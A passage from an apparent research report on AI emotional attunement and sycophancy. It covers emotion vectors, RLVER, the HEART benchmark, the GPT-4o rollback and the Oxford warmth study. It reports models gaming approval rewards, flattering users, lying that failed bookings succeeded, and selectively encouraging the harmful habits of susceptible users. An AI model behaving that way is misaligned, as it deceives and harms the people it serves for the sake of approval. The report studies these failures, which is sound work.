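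and then removed patterns that also occurred in neutral text. The more closely the activations at some later point align with the "sad" vector, for instance, the more strongly the model is representing sadness there.

These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great because a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) has taken away all their pain, and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user's stated mood was the same. They also tested eight messages that called for more than mirroring the user's mood, such as one from someone ignoring chest pains. In all eight, the "loving" vector became more active just before the reply began. Activity at that point also predicted the emotional content of the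 reply better than activity at the end of the user's message (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). The sample is small, but the result suggests that the model represents the tone of its coming reply separately from the user's mood, a separation that XiaoIce's engineers built by hand.

A correlation does not show that the model uses these representations, so the team also added emotion vectors to the activations while the model ran. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude processed descriptions of certain activities made it more likely to say it preferred them, and adding the "hostile" vector made it less likely. The team also reports an effect on sycophancy, so the same representations may affect both how the model comforts users and how it flatters them.

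Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply any feeling. They found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the activations. The vectors mostly track the emotion that matters for the next few words, and the model can attend to earlier text when more context is needed. This is compatible with probes detecting a user's emotion hundreds of tokens later, since a reply to a sad message usually stays on a sad subject.

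Two critiques argue that even the word "functional" goes too far, though neither rules out attuned replies. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's representations only adjust its output. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to the user or to a fictional character. Adding a vector may change the text simply because the model uses such concepts to predict text.

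### Training against a simulated user

A model that can represent a user's disappointment may still respond to it badly. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, tried to improve the responses with a simulated user in place of human raters. The name stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". The team, at the Chinese company Tencent, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, while a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users. The procedure has six steps:

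1. The software picks one of 500 scenarios. Each gives the simulated user a personality, a problem, and a hidden goal that the user must not reveal, such as getting practical advice.
2. The model in training writes a reply. In some versions it first writes out its reasoning, which the simulated user does not see.
3. DeepSeek-V3 assesses how the character would feel about the reply and whether it serves the hidden goal. It then changes the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by between −10 and +10.
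4. DeepSeek-V3 writes the character's next message to match the new score.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the score reaches 100, falls to 0, or the conversation reaches a limit of eight or ten turns (the paper gives both).
6. The reward is the final score divided by 100. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make replies from high-reward conversations more likely.

Suppose the simulated user is the learner driver, with a starting score of 50 and the hidden goal of hearing that the failure was not their fault. The model sympathises (+5), suggests reading the examiner's report (−8) and then calls the examiner unfair (+9). The final score is 56 and the reward is 0.56. In a second conversation, the model sympathises (+5) and then calls the examiner unfair twice (+9 each time), for a final score of 73 and a reward of 0.73. Training makes the replies in the second conversation more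 likely, even if the examiner was right.

On 100 new scenarios, the best version's reported average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model of the time. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's score on a mathematics test barely changed (77.8 before, 76.6 after). Writing out its reasoning helped considerably, since the same training without that step reached an average scenario score of only 61.7.

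This reward is "verifiable" only in a loose sense, because it is another language model's estimate of how an invented person would feel. In mathematics, a program can check a model's answer against the correct one. DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the final test, so the score of 79.2 shows that the trained model can please DeepSeek-V3's characters, but people may react differently. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the simulator's scores correlated strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a correlation can weaken once a model is trained to maximise the score.

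### What an easily pleased user teaches

The standard simulated user often responded well to general encouragement, even when it didn't address the user's hidden goal. Wang and colleagues compared it with a more demanding version that responded well only to replies that addressed the goal. In a check on a fixed set of replies, the standard user's score rose after 52.4% of them and the demanding user's after 33.1%. The table shows the average scores of models trained with each.

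| Simulated user in training | Model writes out reasoning | Score with standard user | Score with demanding user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Standard | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Demanding | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Demanding | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the demanding user produced worse models, even when they were tested with that same user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model rarely earns a reward from such a user and so has little to learn from. The demanding user also revealed less about its feelings and needs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being hard to please.

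Training with the easier simulated user may still reinforce the wrong behaviour. During training, praise and what Wang and colleagues call "deep empathy" became much more common, while advice and analysis of the problem remained rare. They interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy and describe advice as a low-effort shortcut, but praise can be a shortcut too. Their "deep empathy" category also includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life, which a chatbot would have to make up.

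Only some of the hidden goals favour flattery. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios the simulated user wants to hear that they were not at fault, and in 57 they want praise. In another 132 they want help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of what went wrong, so a model that can tell these users apart gets more reward by challenging some of them. But the reward always depends on what the simulated user wants, so when they want to be cleared of blame, it takes no account of whether they deserve it. Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on mathematics, coding and following instructions, none of which would reveal a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Real users can also be easily pleased, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4o partly on their approval.

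### Scoring emotional support

Researchers also need a way to compare finished models. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the healthcare company Hippocratic AI and three American universities, has people and models continue the same conversations. It uses 280 moments from an existing collection of emotional support chats, plus 20 in which a language model has rewritten the person seeking help as angry or resistant. Three people and each model write the next reply, and raters who don't know who wrote what choose between pairs. Language models also act as judges and compare the replies on five dimensions:

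- Human alignment: the reply sounds like something a thoughtful person would say.
- Empathic responsiveness: it acknowledges the person's feelings without judging them.
- Attunement: it picks up the specific details and emotional signals in the conversation.
- Resonance: it moves the conversation forward in a helpful way.
- Task-following: it addresses what the person wants and stays within safe limits.

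Human raters preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. The instructions may have favoured the models, which were required to acknowledge feelings, while the human writers were asked to focus on a natural tone and respect for boundaries. The raters were also onlookers, so the result shows how empathetic the replies seemed, not whether they helped anyone in distress feel better.

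To rank many writers from such pairs, *HEART* uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each writer i a strength θᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

It then converts the strengths to a scale like chess ratings. GPT-5, since superseded, came first with 1612, and the best human replies scored 1510, a gap that implies GPT-5 would win about 64% of the time. Hippocratic AI's own model, Polaris 4.0, came second with 1604. Models that did well on tests of general ability tended to have higher ratings (correlation 0.70), but GPT-o3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had identical general scores, were 116 points apart. How well a model handles supportive conversation therefore seems to depend partly on how its developer trains it, not only on its general ability.

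The language-model judges agreed with human raters 78.7% of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with one another (79.5%). Agreement fell to 61.3% in emotionally ambiguous cases, and where the models differed from the raters, they tended to favour warm replies that could have suited anyone. Training with methods like RLVER, which use a language model's judgement as the reward, could amplify this preference.

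Leading models that had beaten the average human elsewhere only drew level in the 20 hostile conversations, because they kept reassuring and offering solutions while people more often named the tension or set a boundary. With so few cases this is only suggestive, but it points to a skill that a simulated user who warms to encouragement would rarely require.

### Tone of voice and timing

Many voice assistants chain three programs. One turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third program reads it aloud. The transcript of "I'm fine" is the same whether the speaker is laughing or close to tears. To respond to the difference, the system must either label the tone of voice for the language model or use a model that processes the sound directly. *Empathy by Design* reports that software now recognises emotion from voices, faces and text about as well as people do. Recognition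 is only the first step, and the review describes therapists using tone and facial expression to adjust what they do from moment to moment. It also warns that constantly sending such sensitive signals to a company's servers creates a privacy problem.

Timing matters more in speech than in text. People usually leave about 200 milliseconds between speakers, and pauses of more than a second start to feel disruptive. *HEART* therefore proposes that a language model in a voice assistant should begin its reply within about 500 milliseconds. Recognising the speech adds 150 to 300 milliseconds and producing the voice another 100 to 200, for a total of 750 to 1,000. GPT-o3, which ranked third, took almost 14 seconds to begin, while Polaris 4.0 took about 400 milliseconds. The emphasis on speed suits the company that makes Polaris. The benchmark also compares only written replies, so it cannot show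 that any of these models sounds caring aloud. But speed and quality do conflict. RLVER's best model owed much of its score to reasoning it wrote before each reply, and in a spoken conversation the user would have to wait for that reasoning.

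## OpenAI's GPT-4o: what happens when users' approval shapes a chatbot

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI completed the release the next day. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

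OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave a more complicated explanation. When OpenAI trains a model on feedback, it combines reward signals that score replies for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and how much users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

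OpenAI called this an early assessment. It gave no results from retraining the model without each change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a general effect like the one later experiments found with memory profiles.

### Tests that rewarded the same thing

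Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, as well as safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Staff experts talked to the model at length, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

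None of these tests measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style. The users in the A/B test liked the model, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the experts' unease. It released the update and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this update. It recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, and the new reward had trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. A good result therefore showed that the training had worked, but not that the replies were good. To detect the fault, OpenAI needed to test the model on questions where the pleasing answer differs from the right one. For example, a learner driver might ask whether an examiner was unfair when the report lists four serious faults.

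OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance, but had not made it part of its launch process. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before it worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests and promised to let personality or reliability problems block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It had released this update without notice because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce small updates in future.

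### Why approval favours agreement

People usually rate a reply moments after reading it. The learner driver who is told "you're obviously a brilliant driver" may press thumbs-up and then fail the driving test again two months later, but the rating won't reflect that failure. Ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but problems begin when approval outweighs the other signals.

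A simplified formula shows how this can happen. Let

R = (1 − w) × Q + w × A

where R is the total reward for a reply, Q its score on the other signals, A the chance of a thumbs-up, and w the weight given to thumbs. Suppose an honest reply to the learner scores Q = 0.8 and A = 0.5, while a flattering one scores Q = 0.6 and A = 0.9. The honest reply then earns 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering reply 0.6 + 0.3w. These are equal when w is one third. Below that weight training makes honesty more likely, and above it training makes flattery more likely.

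Now suppose another training change makes the other signals slightly worse at detecting flattery, so that the flattering reply scores Q = 0.7. The tipping point falls to w = 0.2, and a weight of 0.25 on thumbs, which was harmless before, now favours flattery. The numbers are invented and OpenAI has more signals, but the example shows how changes that each pass a test alone could fail in combination.

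### Learning which users are easy to please

A chatbot can also win approval in ways other than agreeing with users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They chose situations in which an honest or careful reply might displease the user, including conversations resembling therapy, bookings that fail because of a software error, and political questions. The model had already undergone safety training and at first behaved well in most of these situations.

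When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds of training. It encouraged users' harmful habits, told them that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. This result is not very surprising, given how training on feedback works.

In the more important experiment, which used therapy-like conversations, Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. Most users approved of sound advice. A minority, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, approved when it supported a harmful habit. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else sound advice.

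The arithmetic of average approval explains why. Suppose that ordinary users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while for the susceptible 2% the figures are 30% and 90%. The average approval is then:

- honest advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116
- encouragement for the susceptible only: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

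A chatbot gets the most approval by treating susceptible users differently from other users, a form of personalisation that no one designed. Its replies to susceptible users change completely, but average approval rises so little that a developer who watched only the average would probably miss the increase.

Standard tests did not detect the problem, as the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking instead. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always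 justified harmful replies as good for the user.

All of this took place in simulation. Williams and colleagues gave the model fairly obvious clues about who was susceptible, although they report that the effect remained when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. They found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are also small and old by late 2026. The experiments show that training on approval can produce this kind of targeting, but they are not evidence that GPT-4o targeted users this way. OpenAI has always combined user feedback with other signals.

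### What flattering advice does to a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

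That headline result combines three sets of messages. On open-ended requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher". This appears to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%, because the researchers' chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. A relative increase of 48% would put them at 58%. The researchers chose Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate for that set is zero. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. On statements describing harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

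These percentages count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For the open-ended requests, a model typically did so in 885 of its 3,027 replies. Models therefore tended to approve when they took a position, but they usually didn't take one.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had found them at fault, and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed these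 ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, though half a point on a seven-point scale is still a large effect for one short conversation. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. One likely reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

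There was no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. The differences therefore combine the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. In the live chats, no outsider judged who had been at fault, and some participants may have had little to apologise for. The ratings cover only intentions straight after one conversation, so they can't show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

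### Why people preferred the flatterer

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy having their good opinion of themselves confirmed and consider an adviser fairer when it sides with them. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the label, flattery had more influence on participants who thought their adviser was more objective.

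In *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Parshall interviews Cody Turner, an ethicist at Bentley University, who argues that flattery deprives people of the truth. Turner also argues that flattery may have more effect when it comes from a computer, which users half-consciously regard as more objective than a person.

Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on their judgement. Warm wording did not significantly change that influence either, so in these experiments the harm came from what the reply endorsed rather than its tone. Researchers at Oxford have separately tested whether training a model to sound warm also makes it less accurate.

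The researchers measured only trust and a stated wish to return, so the "dependence" in the study's title is weaker than emotional dependence. But a wish to return shows up in a company's usage figures, and a higher quality rating is close to a thumbs-up. A developer who trained a model on either signal would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the market is unlikely to correct this, and they call for behavioural audits before models are released.

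### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The dispute over GPT-4o continued after OpenAI restored the earlier version. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 is less sycophantic and leads to less unhealthy emotional reliance. Many users found GPT-5 cold. They protested on social media, some writing as if a friend had died, and within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. OpenAI later began sending sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considered safer, so users who chose GPT-4o were no longer guaranteed a reply from it.

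OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and supporters are still protesting. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the "Keep4o" campaign, quotes a supporter who had been counting the months since both withdrawals and insisted that this was not stubbornness, delusion or illness. By then OpenAI had set 23 October as the end date for the oldest version still available to outside developers. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that developers will lose GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

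Replika's users had a similar experience in February 2023, when its maker, Luka, blocked erotic role-play. Many wrote that their companion had turned cold or become a stranger, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March Luka restored the earlier version for people who had joined before February.

After the changes, Replika's users still had a character with the same name and face, and ChatGPT's users still had their chats and saved memories. But saved memories record facts about the user, while much of a chatbot's manner comes from the model's parameters. A new model's replies can therefore seem to come from someone else, even when it uses the same memories. Luka sold Replika as a companion, but people also became attached to GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered as a general assistant.

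The campaigners argue that losing a helpful companion is itself a harm. One of them, who posts as BlueBeba, had recently talked to GPT-4o over live video and praised how it followed gestures, jokes and tone. In October 2026 BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release a model's weights, or parameters, under a suitable licence once it stops developing that model. The company could keep its training data and methods secret and would not have to keep running the model. BlueBeba compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe, and complained that OpenAI considers GPT-4o too outdated to offer but too valuable to give away.

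Much of this argument is sound. It does not require the chatbot to have feelings, or the user to believe that it does. Someone who slept better after talking to GPT-4o and sleeps worse without it has lost something. The word "helpful" is the argument's weak point. Participants in the *Science* study also thought well of the chatbot that gave them worse advice, so a user's praise can't establish that a companion did them good. Harm from the loss doesn't prove that the attachment was healthy either, since a person whose dependence on a chatbot was harmful could suffer most when it went. The argument therefore supports long notice and a gradual transition more strongly than keeping a model forever. Released weights would preserve the companion, but they would also let anyone run it without safeguards, and OpenAI could not withdraw a faulty version as it did in April 2025.

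Nobody knows how many users grieved, because protests attract the people who care most. Users have also complained about losing models other than GPT-4o. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that users are now mourning GPT-5.6 and consider its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Some may just miss a tool that suited their work. The returns of GPT-4o and the old Replika show that users' approval can influence which models a company keeps, as well as how it trains them.

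### Counting attached users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users in April, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people.

OpenAI distinguishes healthy engagement from a worrying pattern it calls emotional reliance, such as when someone shows signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to what this report calls emotional dependence. But OpenAI's published estimate is of possible attachment, which is a looser description, and OpenAI does not say how many of the people it counts have neglected their relationships, well-being or obligations.

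Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are truly attached, and that the software detects 800 of them but wrongly flags 700 of the other 999,000. It would report 1,500 people, or 0.15%, and almost half would be errors. If the software made no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the same reported figure would mean that the true rate was 0.3%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives and that its estimates may change materially.

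Even a perfect count of such messages would leave out people who are attached but never write about it. It would also cover only one week, whereas dependence is persistent. And it could not show whether ChatGPT caused the attachment or lonely people already had the need when they began using it, which the trials described later examine. Still, the estimate makes it reasonable to believe that visible signs of attachment are rare among users as a whole but involve a very large number of people.

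OpenAI also tested how its models respond to such users. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, its automated scoring rated 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, up from 50% for the August version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The 97% figure measures how often the model follows OpenAI's guidelines, and experts can differ about those. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of the replies they rated across mental health, suicide and emotional reliance.

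OpenAI published an example reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over real people. The reply describes the model as adding to the good things people provide, not replacing them, and includes a question about what makes these conversations feel easier. This encourages human company without rejecting the user, though the phrase "really glad", about the user enjoying the chats, attributes a feeling to the model. The tests measured the replies, not whether users went on to see more of their friends.

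### Agency and care in the Model Spec

The October 2025 changes to the Model Spec made some of its aims more explicit, including respect for users' relationships with other people. The October 2026 version describes in more detail what a model should do when a user's immediate wish may not serve them well. Its five values include human agency and care. Newsroom America reports that facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that care means paying attention to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on.

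*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that describes the fault of April 2025 fairly closely. The passage criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also one that privately decides what a person really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, and should then leave the decision to them. In the learner driver's case, the chatbot would be honest about the examiner's report and still let the learner choose when to rebook.

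Mowshowitz considers the new Spec broadly similar to the old one but objects to the removal of "kindness" and "love humanity", which OpenAI had treated as matters of style. The new Spec defines care more as conduct than as affection, which may make it easier to test and gives a model less reason to present itself as a friend. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the document also tells models not to say what they think people want to hear. Constantin adds that, by OpenAI's own account, its models still fall short of the Spec and the company is trying other training methods to close the gap.

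## The Oxford experiment: does training a model to sound warm make it less accurate?

In the *Science* experiments, sycophantic replies influenced people about equally whether the wording was warm or neutral. But developers train or instruct a model to sound warm rather than adding warmth to its finished replies, and this may also change what it tells people. In a *Nature* paper that appeared in April, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models. Its title is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

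Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's wording leads users to infer friendly and trustworthy intent. People who want to seem warm often soften bad news, tell white lies or avoid contradicting others. The researchers expected the text that models learn from to reflect this habit, so that training a model on warm phrasing would also make it more accommodating.

### How the models learned warmth

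The researchers started from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. They sampled equally from six kinds of exchange, including factual questions, requests for advice and requests that ChatGPT refused. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply as if it came from "someone's closest and most supportive friend". The researchers told it to show empathy, offer reassurance, validate feelings and use an inclusive "we", but to keep the facts unchanged.

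A reply to the learner driver like "The report lists four serious faults, two of them at roundabouts" might become "I know how much you wanted this one. The report lists four serious faults, two of them at roundabouts, and we can work on those together." Both versions contain the same facts, so any later loss of accuracy should not come from false statements in the training examples. The researchers checked 50 rewritten replies against the originals.

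They fine-tuned Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. They measured warmth with a score called SocioT Warmth, which uses GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how probable a text is after different openings:

warmth(t) = log P(t | warm openings) − log P(t | cold openings)

Here, t is the text of a reply. The warm openings include "My friend said" and the cold ones "The stranger said", so a positive score means the reply sounds more like a friend than a stranger. The scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes.

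Human raters also found the retrained models' replies warmer. This matters because the score is evidently a poor measure of empathy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with people's judgements of which of two replies was more empathetic. The score matched those judgements in only 31% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The human ratings still support the narrower claim that the training made the models sound warmer.

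### More errors, especially with sad users

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on four sets of questions with known answers. The table shows how much the error rate rose after warmth training, in percentage points.

| Question set | Subject | Questions | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and similar false claims | 125 | 5.4 |
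| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers estimated that warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, an original model was asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina and replied that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version called the question an "intriguing piece of history" and claimed that declassified documents supported the escape.

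The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, reports that GPT-4o's marks agreed with one researcher's on 90% of a sample and with another's on 86%. The analysis left out refusals, except on Disinfo. This may slightly exaggerate the effect in medicine, because the original Llama models refused about 5% of the medical questions and their warm versions almost none. If those questions were hard, answering them would have raised the warm versions' error rates.

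The researchers then added a personal remark to each question. When the remark expressed sadness, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

When the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11.0 percentage points higher than the originals', according to the preprint. Without a false belief, the gap was 7.6 points. The belief itself therefore added about 3.4 points, so sycophancy accounts for only part of the 11-point gap.

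The same caution applies to the widely repeated claim that warm models are "about 40% more likely" to affirm false beliefs. Averaged over the five models in the preprint, warmth training raised the error rate on questions with a false belief and no personal remark from 23.5% to 32.1%, a relative increase of 37%. It raised the error rate on plain questions by about the same proportion, from 18.7% to 25.4%, or 36%.

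### Where "+10 to +30" comes from

The abstract of the *Nature* paper gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average of 7.43. The University of Oxford and news outlets such as The Decoder repeat this range. On their institute's website, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) instead write "up to 30% less accurate", which confuses percentage points with per cent.

The preprint's results for each model help explain the range. The table shows how much higher each warm model's error rate was than its original's, in percentage points, with the four question sets combined.

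| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The range describes the worse results. The researchers tested 90 combinations of model, personal remark and false belief, and the gap reached 10 points in only about a third of them. The gap exceeded 20 points in four combinations, all with Qwen-32b. GPT-4o's gaps ran from about 2 to 8 points.

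The averages also don't show that sadness affected the models differently. It widened the accuracy gap sharply for Qwen-32b and both Llama models but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. The claim that warm models fail sad users most is therefore true of three of the five models, but not of GPT-4o, the only one of the five that was ChatGPT's default model.

### Four controls

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate for reasons unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations.

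The first possible explanation was that warmth training had damaged the models' abilities in general. Warm models scored about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and a test of school mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The test scores make a general loss of ability unlikely in the four larger models, and the refusal rates are evidence against weakened safety training as the cause of the lower accuracy. These results do not rule out damage that appears mainly in free-text answers to factual questions.

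Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and a short reply has less room for the correct answer. Length explains less than half a point of the original 7.43-point rise in errors. After the researchers adjusted for it, warmth training still raised errors by 6.99 points. Each extra 100 characters was associated with only 0.32 points fewer errors.

The most important control was training on a cold style. GPT-4o rewrote the replies to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the result. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore did not by itself make these three models less accurate. The researchers did not train a cold version of Mistral-Small, which had the largest gap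 on plain questions.

Finally, the researchers asked for warmth in the system prompt, without fine-tuning the models. Errors often rose here too, but by less and not in every model. In the preprint, Qwen-32b's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 when the user stated a false belief, which shows that the effect does not require fine-tuning. Llama-70b also adopted a warm manner on request, but its accuracy on plain questions rose by 4.4 points.

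The cold control is weaker evidence than it first appears that warmth itself reduces accuracy. The cold instructions told GPT-4o to deliver information "efficiently and clearly", which alone could improve accuracy and hide some of the accuracy lost through training. The warm instructions told it to validate feelings, and a model might extend this to validating beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth. They did not include a control model trained on the original replies without rewriting.

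### Training on unchanged replies

Shi and colleagues ran that missing control in October 2026. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, once with the replies unchanged and once with warm rewrites based on the Oxford instructions. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on the three tests that best match the Oxford ones. Each cell gives the figure for unchanged replies first, then the figure for warm ones.

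| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9 / −9 | −2 / −6 | −2 / −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −3 / −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | −3 / −2 | −14 / −5 | −10 / −9 |

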